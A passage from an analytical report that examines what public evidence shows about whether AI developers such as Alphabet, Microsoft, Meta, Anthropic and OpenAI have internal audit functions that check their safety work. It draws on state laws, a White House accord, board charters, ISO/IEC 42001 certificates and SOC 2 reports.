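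An outside compliance audit does not replace internal audit. It also has the usual weakness that the developer writes much of the standard it is judged by, so a company with a vague framework will pass more easily. But the Illinois audit also covers the developer's internal controls (DLA Piper, 2026), which should lead the auditor to ask who inside the company checks whether the safety procedures work. The auditor would have good reason to read the reports of any internal audit team that covers safety, and might record the lack of such a team as a weakness, although the law does not require one.

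Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes a requirement to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and a ban on auditors with a financial interest in the developer. Depending on how much the companies redact, these reports could become the best public evidence on internal audit at private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

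SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and an early version offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on their independence and conduct. A developer could obtain a certificate or hire an enrolled auditor without having anyone inside the company who reports to the board on safety independently of the executives.

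### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Elon Musk (xAI). Meta and Nvidia have not signed the EU Code. Microsoft and Amazon have, but they did not sign the accord.

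The companies agreed to four layers of control, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the models from hacking into other systems. It will "empower an internal team" to ensure that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. It will have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board will oversee this work and receive reports from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators".

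As written, this is closer to internal audit of safety than anything in the state laws, because the team's remit is AI safety and it reports to directors who are independent of management. The reference to internal auditors also suggests that the drafters had something like the third line in mind.

However, the wording does not make the team itself independent. A company could choose people from its safety division, under an executive who also approves releases, and send their reports to the board committee. It is also unclear whether the team only confirms repairs or also makes them. Making them would raise the same problem as Nasdaq's withdrawn rule. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a team that will also fix any issues.

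According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company can also choose its own outside auditor or evaluator. The accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify one testing method for all companies. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four steps includes a deadline or a duty to publish, so a company could complete or postpone them all without anyone outside knowing. However, the text states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

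### Whether federal law could override the states

The accord is not a statute and leaves the state laws in force. Congress could override them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to prepare a legislative proposal that would override conflicting ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so both efforts depend on a court or Congress.

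The White House (2026) then issued a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still a proposal in July 2026. On 4 October Trump announced an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. In late October Crowell & Moring described the federal approach as light regulation that relies on voluntary commitments.

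A federal override would matter most in Illinois, where audits do not begin until 2028. If the override came before then, outsiders might never see an audit report. Developers have already published frameworks under SB 53, and those would remain available even if Congress ended the duty to update them.

### What a signature reveals

A company that signs the EU Code commits to making someone responsible for assurance. Signing does not show that it has an audit team, because the Code lets it assign the job in other ways. Under the accord, a company promises to have a team, but that team need not be independent of management, and the promise does not show that the team exists.

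Signatures are also weak evidence because companies without internal audit of safety have almost as much reason to sign as companies with it. The starting probability that a company's internal audit covers AI safety is again 50%. If, purely for illustration, 90% of companies with such an audit would sign the Code and 80% of those without it would, then out of 100 companies, 45 with the audit and 40 without it would sign. A signature therefore raises the probability only to 45 / 85, or about 53%.

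With the same figures, a company's refusal to sign would lower the chance that it has the audit to 33%, because five companies with the audit and ten without it would refuse. Outsiders can probably learn less than this from Meta's refusal, because Meta objected to the Code as a whole and later promised in the accord to have an internal team check its safety controls.

A specific statement about who checks would be more informative than either signature. If a developer's published framework names its internal audit function and describes what that function examines, SB 53 gives the developer a legal reason to make the description true.

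## What listed companies disclose about their internal audit

Listed companies must publish much more about their governance than OpenAI or Anthropic must. SEC rules require a US company to describe its board's role in risk oversight in the proxy statement, and most large companies publish their audit committee's charter online. These documents are good evidence of whether an internal audit function exists, because lawyers check them and shareholders can sue over misleading ones. They are much weaker evidence of what the auditors examine, since companies keep audit plans and reports private.

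Annual reports add little on this point. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) and Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) refer readers to the proxy statement for governance. The main exception is cybersecurity, where the SEC requires each annual report to explain how the company manages the risk, how the board oversees it and whether outside assessors or auditors take part. The SEC has no equivalent rule for the dangerous capabilities of AI models.

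### Alphabet

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has an internal audit department even though Nasdaq does not require one. Under Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, revised on 22 October 2025, the audit committee oversees the department's objectives, independence, performance and annual plan. Its chair meets the "internal auditing executive" separately at least once a quarter. The committee also reviews significant issues the auditors raise in their reports to management.

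On paper, this is less than the IIA's Standards require. The committee reviews the executive's appointment, whereas under the Standards the board should authorise both the appointment and any removal. The charter doesn't mention the department's budget or specify the executive's reporting line. It has the committee rely on management and the outside auditors for its view of internal controls, and doesn't mention the internal auditors there. Alphabet's practice may be stricter, because the charter describes its list of duties as a guide that the committee can supplement.

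The committee oversees financial risks and risks to operations and infrastructure, "particularly reliability, business continuity, and capacity". AI does not appear in the charter. The committee would clearly oversee the risk of a data centre failure, but the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would not fit easily into either category. The committee's channel for anonymous complaints covers accounting, internal controls and audit matters, so a researcher who thought a safety test had gone wrong would probably have to use another channel.

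The committee's earlier charter was wider, covering data privacy, security, and civil and human rights, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024). It was then called the Audit and Compliance Committee, and Alphabet (2024) told shareholders that regular reports from this committee and from senior managers kept the board deeply involved in overseeing AI strategy. The directors who oversaw internal audit therefore also helped oversee AI.

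Alphabet split the committee in October 2025. It had agreed to set up a separate risk committee when it settled a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust compliance, so the change was not mainly about AI. The new Risk and Compliance Committee oversees the company's principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Its charter mentions neither AI nor internal audit. The committee receives reports from management and can investigate with full access to records and staff.

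The charter of the new Risk and Compliance Committee also excludes any risk that the board oversees directly, which could leave much of AI risk outside the committee's remit. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) says the full board has ultimate oversight of AI strategy and risk, and the committee helps with AI-related risks "as needed". Alphabet created the committee in October 2025. It met once that year and must meet at least four times a year.

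The split may matter less in practice because the same three directors, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, make up both committees. If the head of internal audit told the Audit Committee about a failure in DeepMind's safety tests, every member of the Risk and Compliance Committee would hear about it too. But internal audit would first have to choose to examine those tests, because neither charter directs it to.

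In 2026 a group of shareholders proposed adding AI to the charter of Alphabet's Audit Committee. They argued that the October changes had left an accountability gap, and that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had each given a board committee responsibility for AI. The board recommended voting against the proposal. It replied that operational teams identify and reduce AI risks, that senior managers and AI governance teams oversee this work, and that the full board oversees AI strategy and risk with help from its committees.

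The board described itself and what the three lines model calls the first and second lines. It did not mention internal audit, although an independent check on AI controls would have helped its case. That makes the omission more informative than it would be in a blog post. Suppose a company whose internal auditors covered AI safety would mention this in such an argument half the time, and a company without such audits would falsely claim them 2% of the time. The omission would then lower the estimated probability that the company has such audits from 50% to about 34%. These figures are again only illustrative, and the board may have left out internal audit simply because the proposal was about committees.

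The proposal won about 3.7% of the vote. That understates its support among outside investors, because Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7% of the voting power. If both voted against it, roughly 9% of the other votes cast were in favour. A separate proposal won about 12%, based on the counts in Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026), but it asked for a published report on how Alphabet oversees the use of data in AI, not for any change to internal audit.

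### Whether Alphabet's auditors review Google DeepMind

Neither the two committee charters nor the proxy statement's account of risk oversight describes Alphabet's auditors reviewing Google DeepMind's safety work. Lack of access is unlikely to prevent such a review, since the Audit Committee can investigate any matter with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. Google has signed the EU Code, but the Code allows someone other than internal audit to provide assurance to the board.

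Several other checks that Alphabet describes could be mistaken for internal audit. Google keeps an "auditable" record of its AI models and applications, which tracks where their data came from and how Google uses it. The record would help an auditor, but it is not evidence that an auditor has examined anything. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, images, audio, video and AI agents. The board cited these exercises in response to a proposal about misinformation, which concerns what Google's products tell their users rather than severe risks such as help with biological weapons.

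Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, is in charge of much of this work. He oversees teams responsible for content policy, responsible AI development, legal affairs, risk and compliance. These teams can usefully challenge product staff, but they belong to the second line because they report to a senior executive. Google also works with outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, but they are not internal auditors either.

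### Microsoft

Microsoft describes its internal audit more fully than Alphabet does. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) states that internal audit provides "independent and objective audit, investigative, and advisory services" to give assurance that the company is addressing its risks. The description closely follows the IIA's definition and is not limited to finance. The Audit Committee reviews internal audit's assessment every quarter.

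The proxy statement also says that a central risk team coordinates assessments across Microsoft and works with internal audit so that both concentrate on the most significant risks. Internal audit reviews the programmes that business teams run to comply with regulation around the world. Microsoft has signed the EU Code, so these programmes presumably include one for the AI Act. If the auditors have reviewed that programme, they have probably looked at some controls on severe risks, but Microsoft does not list the programmes they have reviewed.

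Microsoft says in its description of internal audit that it has built AI tools and automation into the audit process to improve visibility and speed up reporting. This means that the auditors use AI, for example to search large sets of records, but it is not evidence that they audit Microsoft's AI models.

Microsoft's full board oversees AI strategy risk directly, and its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee helps it with AI governance and regulation. That committee also covers responsible AI policies and the misuse of Microsoft's services. The Audit Committee asks about all significant risks, but it does not assess management's response to risks that the board oversees itself or has assigned to another committee. An audit of Microsoft's dangerous-capability tests would therefore concern both committees, because the Audit Committee oversees the auditors and the policy committee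 is likely to know more about the subject. In the 2025 financial year, only one director, John Stanton, sat on both.

This division can work if internal audit's reports on AI reach both committees. At Alphabet the same directors receive everything but have fewer separate opportunities to notice a gap, so neither arrangement is clearly better.

The evidence that Microsoft's chief audit executive is independent is encouraging but incomplete. *Julia Charter*, a profile on the third-party site The Org, lists Julia Denman as Microsoft's Chief Audit and Risk Executive since 2014 and states that she reports to the Audit Committee. This reporting line is important because Satya Nadella is both chief executive and chairman of the board, while the Audit Committee consists only of independent directors.

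Her title also suggests that her roles may conflict. According to the profile, her team manages risk and compliance as well as evaluating the business. If she runs Microsoft's risk management, she is partly responsible for work that internal audit should check, and a third party would have to check that work instead. The profile is brief and may be out of date, so it is weak evidence that the roles overlap in practice. Microsoft's internal audit charter or the Audit Committee's minutes would show whether they do.

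Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page has a newer proxy statement, for the shareholders' meeting on 8 December 2026, so some of the committees' duties may have changed since 2025. Microsoft's safety framework, which mentions "independent internal audit", gives separate evidence about what the auditors cover.

| Question | Alphabet | Microsoft, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does an internal audit function exist? | Yes | Yes |
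| Is it independent? | Partly shown: the Audit Committee oversees its independence and plan, but the charter gives no reporting line | Largely shown: Microsoft describes it as independent, and a third-party profile gives a line to the Audit Committee |
| Does its remit include AI safety? | Unclear: the charters do not mention AI | Plausible: it covers risk and compliance in general, but Microsoft's description does not specify AI safety |
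| Has it audited safety work? | Unknown: the charters and proxy statement describe no such audit | Unknown: the proxy statement describes reviews of compliance programmes, without naming them |
| Did the board receive and act on the findings? | The committee reviews significant issues, but their content is private | The committee reviews an assessment every quarter, but its content is private |

### Meta and its privacy order

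Meta's audit and risk oversight committee oversees its internal audit function. The company gave the committee that name in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. It also widened the committee's charter to include a yearly review of the main ways people could use Meta's services to cause harm or undermine public safety. Misuse of an AI model would fit that wording well. However, the charter gives this duty to the committee, which could rely on managers' reports without asking internal audit to check them.

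Privacy is the clearest case of independent checking at Meta that goes beyond finance. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required Facebook to hire an outside professional to assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook had learned of the Cambridge Analytica misuse during that period, in December 2015.

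In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and replaced the order with a much stricter one, which a federal court approved in 2020. The new order runs for 20 years and requires the company to review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launch and record its decisions. An independent assessor examines the whole programme every two years for gaps as well as compliance.

The new order addresses the weakness of the earlier assessments by requiring the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying primarily on statements by management. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Every quarter the assessor reports to a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Mark Zuckerberg cannot dismiss on his own even though he controls most of the votes. Zuckerberg must also certify the company's compliance himself, and he risks civil and criminal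 penalties if the certification is false.

The assessor has many of the same protections as an internal audit function, and a regulator can enforce them. But it is not one, because it covers only privacy and its authority comes from the FTC's order, not the board. An equivalent order for AI safety would let an assessor rerun a sample of dangerous-capability tests, ask whether the tests were adequate, and report to directors without going through the research division.

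There is also some public evidence that this kind of checking finds problems. In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order further and reported that the independent assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. Meta disputed the FTC's case. Outsiders learned of these findings only because the FTC chose to mention them, and they might never have heard of similar findings by an internal auditor.

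Meta's internal auditors work on privacy too. According to the company's public description of its privacy programme, their task is to provide independent assurance on the programme and its controls. But a privacy audit of an AI model would normally check whether Meta had the right to use people's data and whether the model could reveal it. A model could pass that audit and still help an attacker find flaws in a power company's software. Meta's privacy work shows that a large developer's internal auditors can learn a technical subject outside finance, but not whether they have examined severe-risk controls or what the board did with the results.

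### Amazon

Amazon also has an internal audit function, which its audit committee oversees. Some shareholders have asked for clearer oversight of AI there too, but a 2024 proposal for a separate board committee on AI failed after Amazon's board opposed it. The new committee would not necessarily have changed internal audit's remit.

Outside auditors regularly examine the security controls of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, including who can enter its data centres and who can reach customers' data. Amazon publishes a summary of their conclusions. Similar controls help protect model weights from theft, so these audits have some bearing on severe risks, but they do not test whether a model is dangerous or whether Amazon made a sound decision to release it. The audits are also done by an outside firm, largely to reassure customers, so they are not evidence that Amazon's internal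 auditors have reported on AI safety to the board. Amazon's audit plan would show whether the internal auditors have done so.

### SpaceX, Z.ai and MiniMax

SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026, so SpaceX's board is now ultimately responsible for overseeing xAI's safety work. US rules do not require a company to state in its offering documents whether it has internal audit, though it may choose to. The charter of SpaceX's audit committee would be a better source on whether SpaceX has internal audit and how independent it is.

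Even strong evidence that SpaceX has internal audit would be only weak evidence that its auditors review Grok's safety. SpaceX launches rockets, runs a satellite network and holds large government contracts, so its auditors have plenty of other work, much of it involving serious risks. Internal audit would cover AI safety only if the audit plan specifically included xAI's model tests or release decisions.

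Hong Kong's rules should eventually make it clearer what internal audit Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu) and MiniMax have. Companies preparing to list there commonly hire an internal control consultant and describe the consultant's review in the prospectus. The consultant typically checks procedures such as purchasing, payroll and financial reporting, and management fixes any weaknesses before the listing. The review is done once, usually for management and the banks that sponsor the listing, so it is not internal audit unless the consultant also has a continuing mandate from the board.

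The corporate governance reports that the Code requires are more useful. Z.ai and MiniMax must publish their first, covering 2026, by the end of April 2027. If either company has an internal audit function, its report's description of the board's annual review of risk management may give some indication of whether the auditors examine more than the financial accounts.

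## What is known about OpenAI and Anthropic from hiring, boards and certificates

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI is still private in December 2026. Nasdaq has no rule on internal audit, so the listing doesn't show that Anthropic has an internal audit function. But Anthropic must now meet the same duties on financial controls and disclosure as Alphabet and Microsoft, and outsiders will soon have better documents about Anthropic than about OpenAI.

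### Anthropic's offering documents

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the SEC. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. It sent the SEC five confidential amendments before filing publicly on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), and added its third-quarter results on 2 November.

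A statement in an S-1 is better evidence than the same statement in a blog post, because investors can sue over a material falsehood without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But an S-1 does not have to describe internal audit, or even the board's role in overseeing risk. A company that knows of a material weakness in its financial controls will normally disclose it as a risk factor. Press coverage of Anthropic's filing focused on voting power, losses and computing contracts, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic told investors about its auditors or financial controls.

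Anthropic left the "emerging growth company" box unchecked on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). That is nearly four times the limit for that status, so Anthropic will need the outside auditor's attestation. Its financial year ends in December, which gives the following timetable under the current rules.

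| When | Document | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of March 2027 | First annual report, for 2026 | The executives' first certificates; how Anthropic manages cybersecurity risk, and whether outside assessors or auditors take part |
| During 2027 | First proxy statement | The board's role in risk oversight; perhaps which committee oversees internal audit |
| Early 2028 | Second annual report, for 2027 | Management's assessment of financial controls and the outside auditor's attestation |

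If the SEC adopts its proposal on filer categories, the attestation would move to early 2032.

Anthropic has a lot of work to do before that assessment. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, and it has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In the first half of the year it also recorded $72.4 billion of losses from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Each of these needs documented and tested controls. If Anthropic has internal auditors, or is hiring them, they will probably work on the accounts first.

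Anthropic's public S-1 of 26 October had blanks where investors expected third-quarter figures. One plausible explanation, according to National Law Review, is that Anthropic had not finished its quarterly reporting. The quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, so the blanks are weak evidence about the quality of its controls.

In the November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety framework for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, as Rijo reports. The warning is based on internal estimates, and a company has a commercial reason to delay declaring such a threshold met if doing so brings extra safety duties. An internal auditor could examine how the staff made the estimates, who could overrule them and whether the board knew how uncertain they were. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic tracks the threshold, but it doesn't show that anyone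 independent of management checks the tracking.

### OpenAI's accounts and listing plans

OpenAI has deferred its share offering to 2027, according to AI Central, a newsletter. It has no public S-1, but it may already have submitted a draft to the SEC confidentially, as Anthropic did nearly five months before its public filing. Listing on the NYSE would require OpenAI to have internal audit, while listing on Nasdaq would not.

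OpenAI has outside auditors for its accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, recounts that OpenAI's audited 2025 statement became public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified. A private company can pass an external financial audit like this one without having any internal auditors.

### What hiring can show

Job advertisements are often the earliest public sign that a private company is building an internal audit function. An advertisement describes the planned work and shows that the company intended to fill the post on the date it appeared, but not that anyone took the job. When the page disappears, the company may have hired someone or dropped the idea.

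In a job advertisement, the description of the work matters more than the job title. A manager who documents controls for Sarbanes-Oxley and reports to the chief accounting officer is part of management, even if the advertisement uses the word "audit". An advertisement for a head of internal audit who reports to the chair of the audit committee would be evidence that the function both exists and is independent. It would be evidence on safety only if the work included something like audits of dangerous-capability tests, release decisions or the protection of model weights. "Technology audit" is too vague, because it usually means checking ordinary business controls, such as who can change the billing system.

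Three known senior roles at OpenAI are easy to confuse with that of a chief audit executive, but none of them shows whether the company has one. In October 2024 it announced Scott Schools, previously at Uber, as chief compliance officer, which is a second-line role. By January 2026, while preparing for a possible listing, it had hired Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer, a role that involves preparing the accounts. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks, including capability evaluations and safeguards. That job is about model safety, but whoever holds it runs the work that an internal auditor would check.

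On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would need to direct its talent even more towards "double- and triple-checking" that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. More checking by researchers could well make the models safer, but it would still be first-line work if the second and third checks came from colleagues of the people who did the first.

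### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic lists seven board members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some rules on independent directors but not from the rules on audit committees. After a transition of up to a year, every member of the audit committee must be independent. The Amodeis are executives, so the committee's members would have to come from the other five current directors.

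Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). She therefore helps select candidates for the board that oversees her work. This slightly weakens the independence of any internal audit function, because auditors need directors who will back them against management.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell when Anthropic filed in October. Alphabet has no committee with safety in its name, so it is clearer at Anthropic which committee should receive a report on a failed safety test. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell has been finance chief of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, as Anthropic noted when he joined, so he will know what internal auditors do. Their experience makes them more likely to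 ask for independent checks, but the committee could rely entirely on reports from Anthropic's own researchers.

Under SEC rules, a listed company's audit committee can hire its own advisers, and the company must pay for them. Anthropic's audit committee could use this power to hire outside specialists to examine a safety problem that affected the company's accounts or disclosures. The rules don't give a safety committee the same power, although Anthropic's board could grant it. Neither committee necessarily has its own auditors. The simplest arrangement would be one internal audit function that reports to both.

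Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can remove the directors it elects but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

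The trust could protect internal audit indirectly. If Anthropic's chief audit executive reported that the company had released a model before finishing a required test, and management wanted to dismiss that person, the directors would decide. People with no shares in the company would have chosen most of those directors. A chief audit executive would have less protection at a company where the founders elect the whole board. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them, and calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

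Trustees need information before they can use their power. In October 2026 the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). As a physicist, he can ask good questions about an evaluation, but he can't go through the test records of every release himself. According to an unverified blog post, *The Filing* (2026), the trust can request external review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. If that is right, the trust has some say over who checks management's account, though the reviewers would be external evaluators rather than internal auditors.

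The trust's purpose is also too broad to audit against. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of advanced AI. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts say the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure this. An auditor would have no usable criterion for judging whether Anthropic had benefited humanity, but could check whether it had kept a promise in its safety framework to run a particular test before release.

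### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so the board could not tell how well they worked. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, found a breakdown in trust and concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. By Toner's account, the board lacked a source of information on safety processes that did not depend on the chief executive, which internal audit is supposed to provide.

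OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. In September it made the committee independent, without Altman and led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee could delay a release and would receive regular reports on how models were monitored after release.

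The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had investigated the plan and attached conditions before letting it proceed. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out the main ones:

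- The committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the business, and oversees safety and security across both.
- It can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds that OpenAI has set.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the business, whose meetings the chair can observe.
- On questions of safety and security, directors of the business may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

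These powers are unusually strong, because the committee can block a product, which an internal audit function never does, and it doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. But it makes decisions using evidence it receives from others, and under the 2024 arrangement those others are company leaders. If they reported that a new model passed its cyberattack tests but left out that the testers had only three days, the committee would have the power to stop the release but might not know it had a reason to.

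The committee can get outside advice. In 2024 OpenAI said it would consult outside specialists, including Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency. Such advisers can tell directors which questions to ask, but they don't do the work of auditors unless they can also pull records, interview the testers and follow up on fixes. Neither OpenAI's 2024 description nor the main conditions of 2025 gives the committee its own audit staff.

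The Foundation probably has a separate audit committee. California requires a charity to appoint one, and to have an outside accountant audit its accounts, if it reports to the state's attorney general and has gross revenue of $2 million or more in a year. The charity's employees can't sit on the committee. The law concerns the charity's finances and doesn't require internal audit, so it provides little evidence about safety auditing. A stock exchange's audit committee rules will apply to the business only when it lists.

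### ISO/IEC 42001 and its internal audits

Only certificates can show outsiders that a private developer has carried out an internal audit. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether staff follow it in practice. The organisation defines the scope and criteria of each audit, chooses objective and impartial auditors, and reports the results to the relevant managers.

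The last requirement separates a clause 9.2 audit from internal audit in the narrow sense, because the results don't have to go further than management. The standard doesn't require a chief audit executive or a permanent team. A company can comply by having an employee from another department do the audit or by hiring a consultant for two weeks a year.

An outside certifier issues the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The certifier visits at least once a year and looks at the company's internal audits each time, so a current certificate is good evidence that the company has carried out internal audits of some kind.

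Several large developers hold the certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one from the certifier Schellman, and presented it as validation of how the company identifies and reduces the risks of its AI systems. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Microsoft obtained one in 2025 for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Google Cloud also holds one. Companies can add services later, so coverage depends on the scope printed on the current certificate.

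A certificate for a cloud service or an office assistant may not cover the team that decides whether a new model is too dangerous to release. Suppose a developer's procedures require a signed risk assessment before each product launch. The auditor checks 12 launches, finds 12 signed assessments and correctly reports that staff followed the procedure. But the assessments deal with privacy, bias and misleading answers. The auditor never sees the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, because they happen months earlier in a research division outside the certified scope.

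Even if those tests are in scope, the audit might only be a compliance review, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the criterion is that researchers must test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a weak test would satisfy it. Anthropic's certificate doesn't show whether its auditors went further than checking compliance.

OpenAI's business products are certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an older information security standard that has the same requirement for internal audits. So OpenAI too has had internal audits in the loose sense, at least of how it protects information. Depending on their scope, these audits may have covered controls that help prevent the theft of model weights, but they would not have covered whether a model is safe to release.

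### SOC 2 reports

Companies that sell software to other businesses also often advertise a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes it under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The firm examines controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

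OpenAI and Anthropic both have Type 2 reports, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have them for their cloud services. A Type 2 report is more useful than an ISO certificate to customers who want to know whether a developer's staff can read their data, because the accountants describe their tests and list the exceptions they found. Developers usually share the full report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

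A SOC 2 report is weaker evidence of internal audit than an ISO certificate. Under the SOC 2 criteria, a company should evaluate its own controls and tell the right people about failures. Internal audit is one way to do that, but management reviews or outside security tests can also be enough. If the company has internal audit, the full report may describe it, so a large customer who has read the report may know more about this than the public does.

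| | Internal audit function | ISO/IEC 42001 internal audit | SOC 2 examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | A team with a mandate from the board | Anyone impartial whom the company selects | An outside accounting firm |
| Who receives the results | The board and senior management | The relevant managers | Management and, in confidence, customers |
| Who sets the scope | The board, on the chief audit executive's advice | The company | The company, within five set categories |
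| What the public can see | Usually nothing | The certificate, which the outside certifier issues | Sometimes a short summary |

None of the three has to include severe risks.

### The five questions for Anthropic and OpenAI

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does an internal audit function exist? | Likely but unconfirmed: its size and its new duties on financial controls make one useful, and its ISO certificate shows only internal audits in the loose sense | Unconfirmed: its size and plans to list make one plausible, but no rule requires one yet |
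| Is it independent? | Unknown: Nasdaq requires an independent audit committee, but not that internal auditors report to it | Unknown: the Safety and Security Committee is independent of management, but that says nothing about any auditors |
| Does its remit include AI safety? | Unknown: ISO audits cover the AI management system, which may or may not include severe risks | Unknown: ISO audits cover information security |
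| Has it audited safety work? | Unknown: the reports of its ISO audits are private | Unknown: the reports of its ISO audits are private |
| Did the board receive and act on the findings? | Unknown: the safety and risk committee could receive them | Unknown: the Safety and Security Committee could receive them and stop a release |

The answers should become clearer for Anthropic first. Its audit committee's charter and its 2027 proxy statement could answer the first two questions, and a charter that named AI safety would partly answer the third. Anthropic's other public documents overlap too much to count as separate evidence. Anthropic describes its risk assessments in an online Transparency Hub, and Anthropic (2025) answered the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's questions about its risk practices largely by referring readers to that hub.

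Less is known about two other unlisted developers, Mistral AI and DeepSeek. Mistral, in France, has signed the EU Code, but that does not show that it has internal audit. DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, has not signed the Code. Unlike Z.ai and MiniMax, it is not listed in Hong Kong, where listed companies without internal audit must explain why.

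## What the published safety frameworks say

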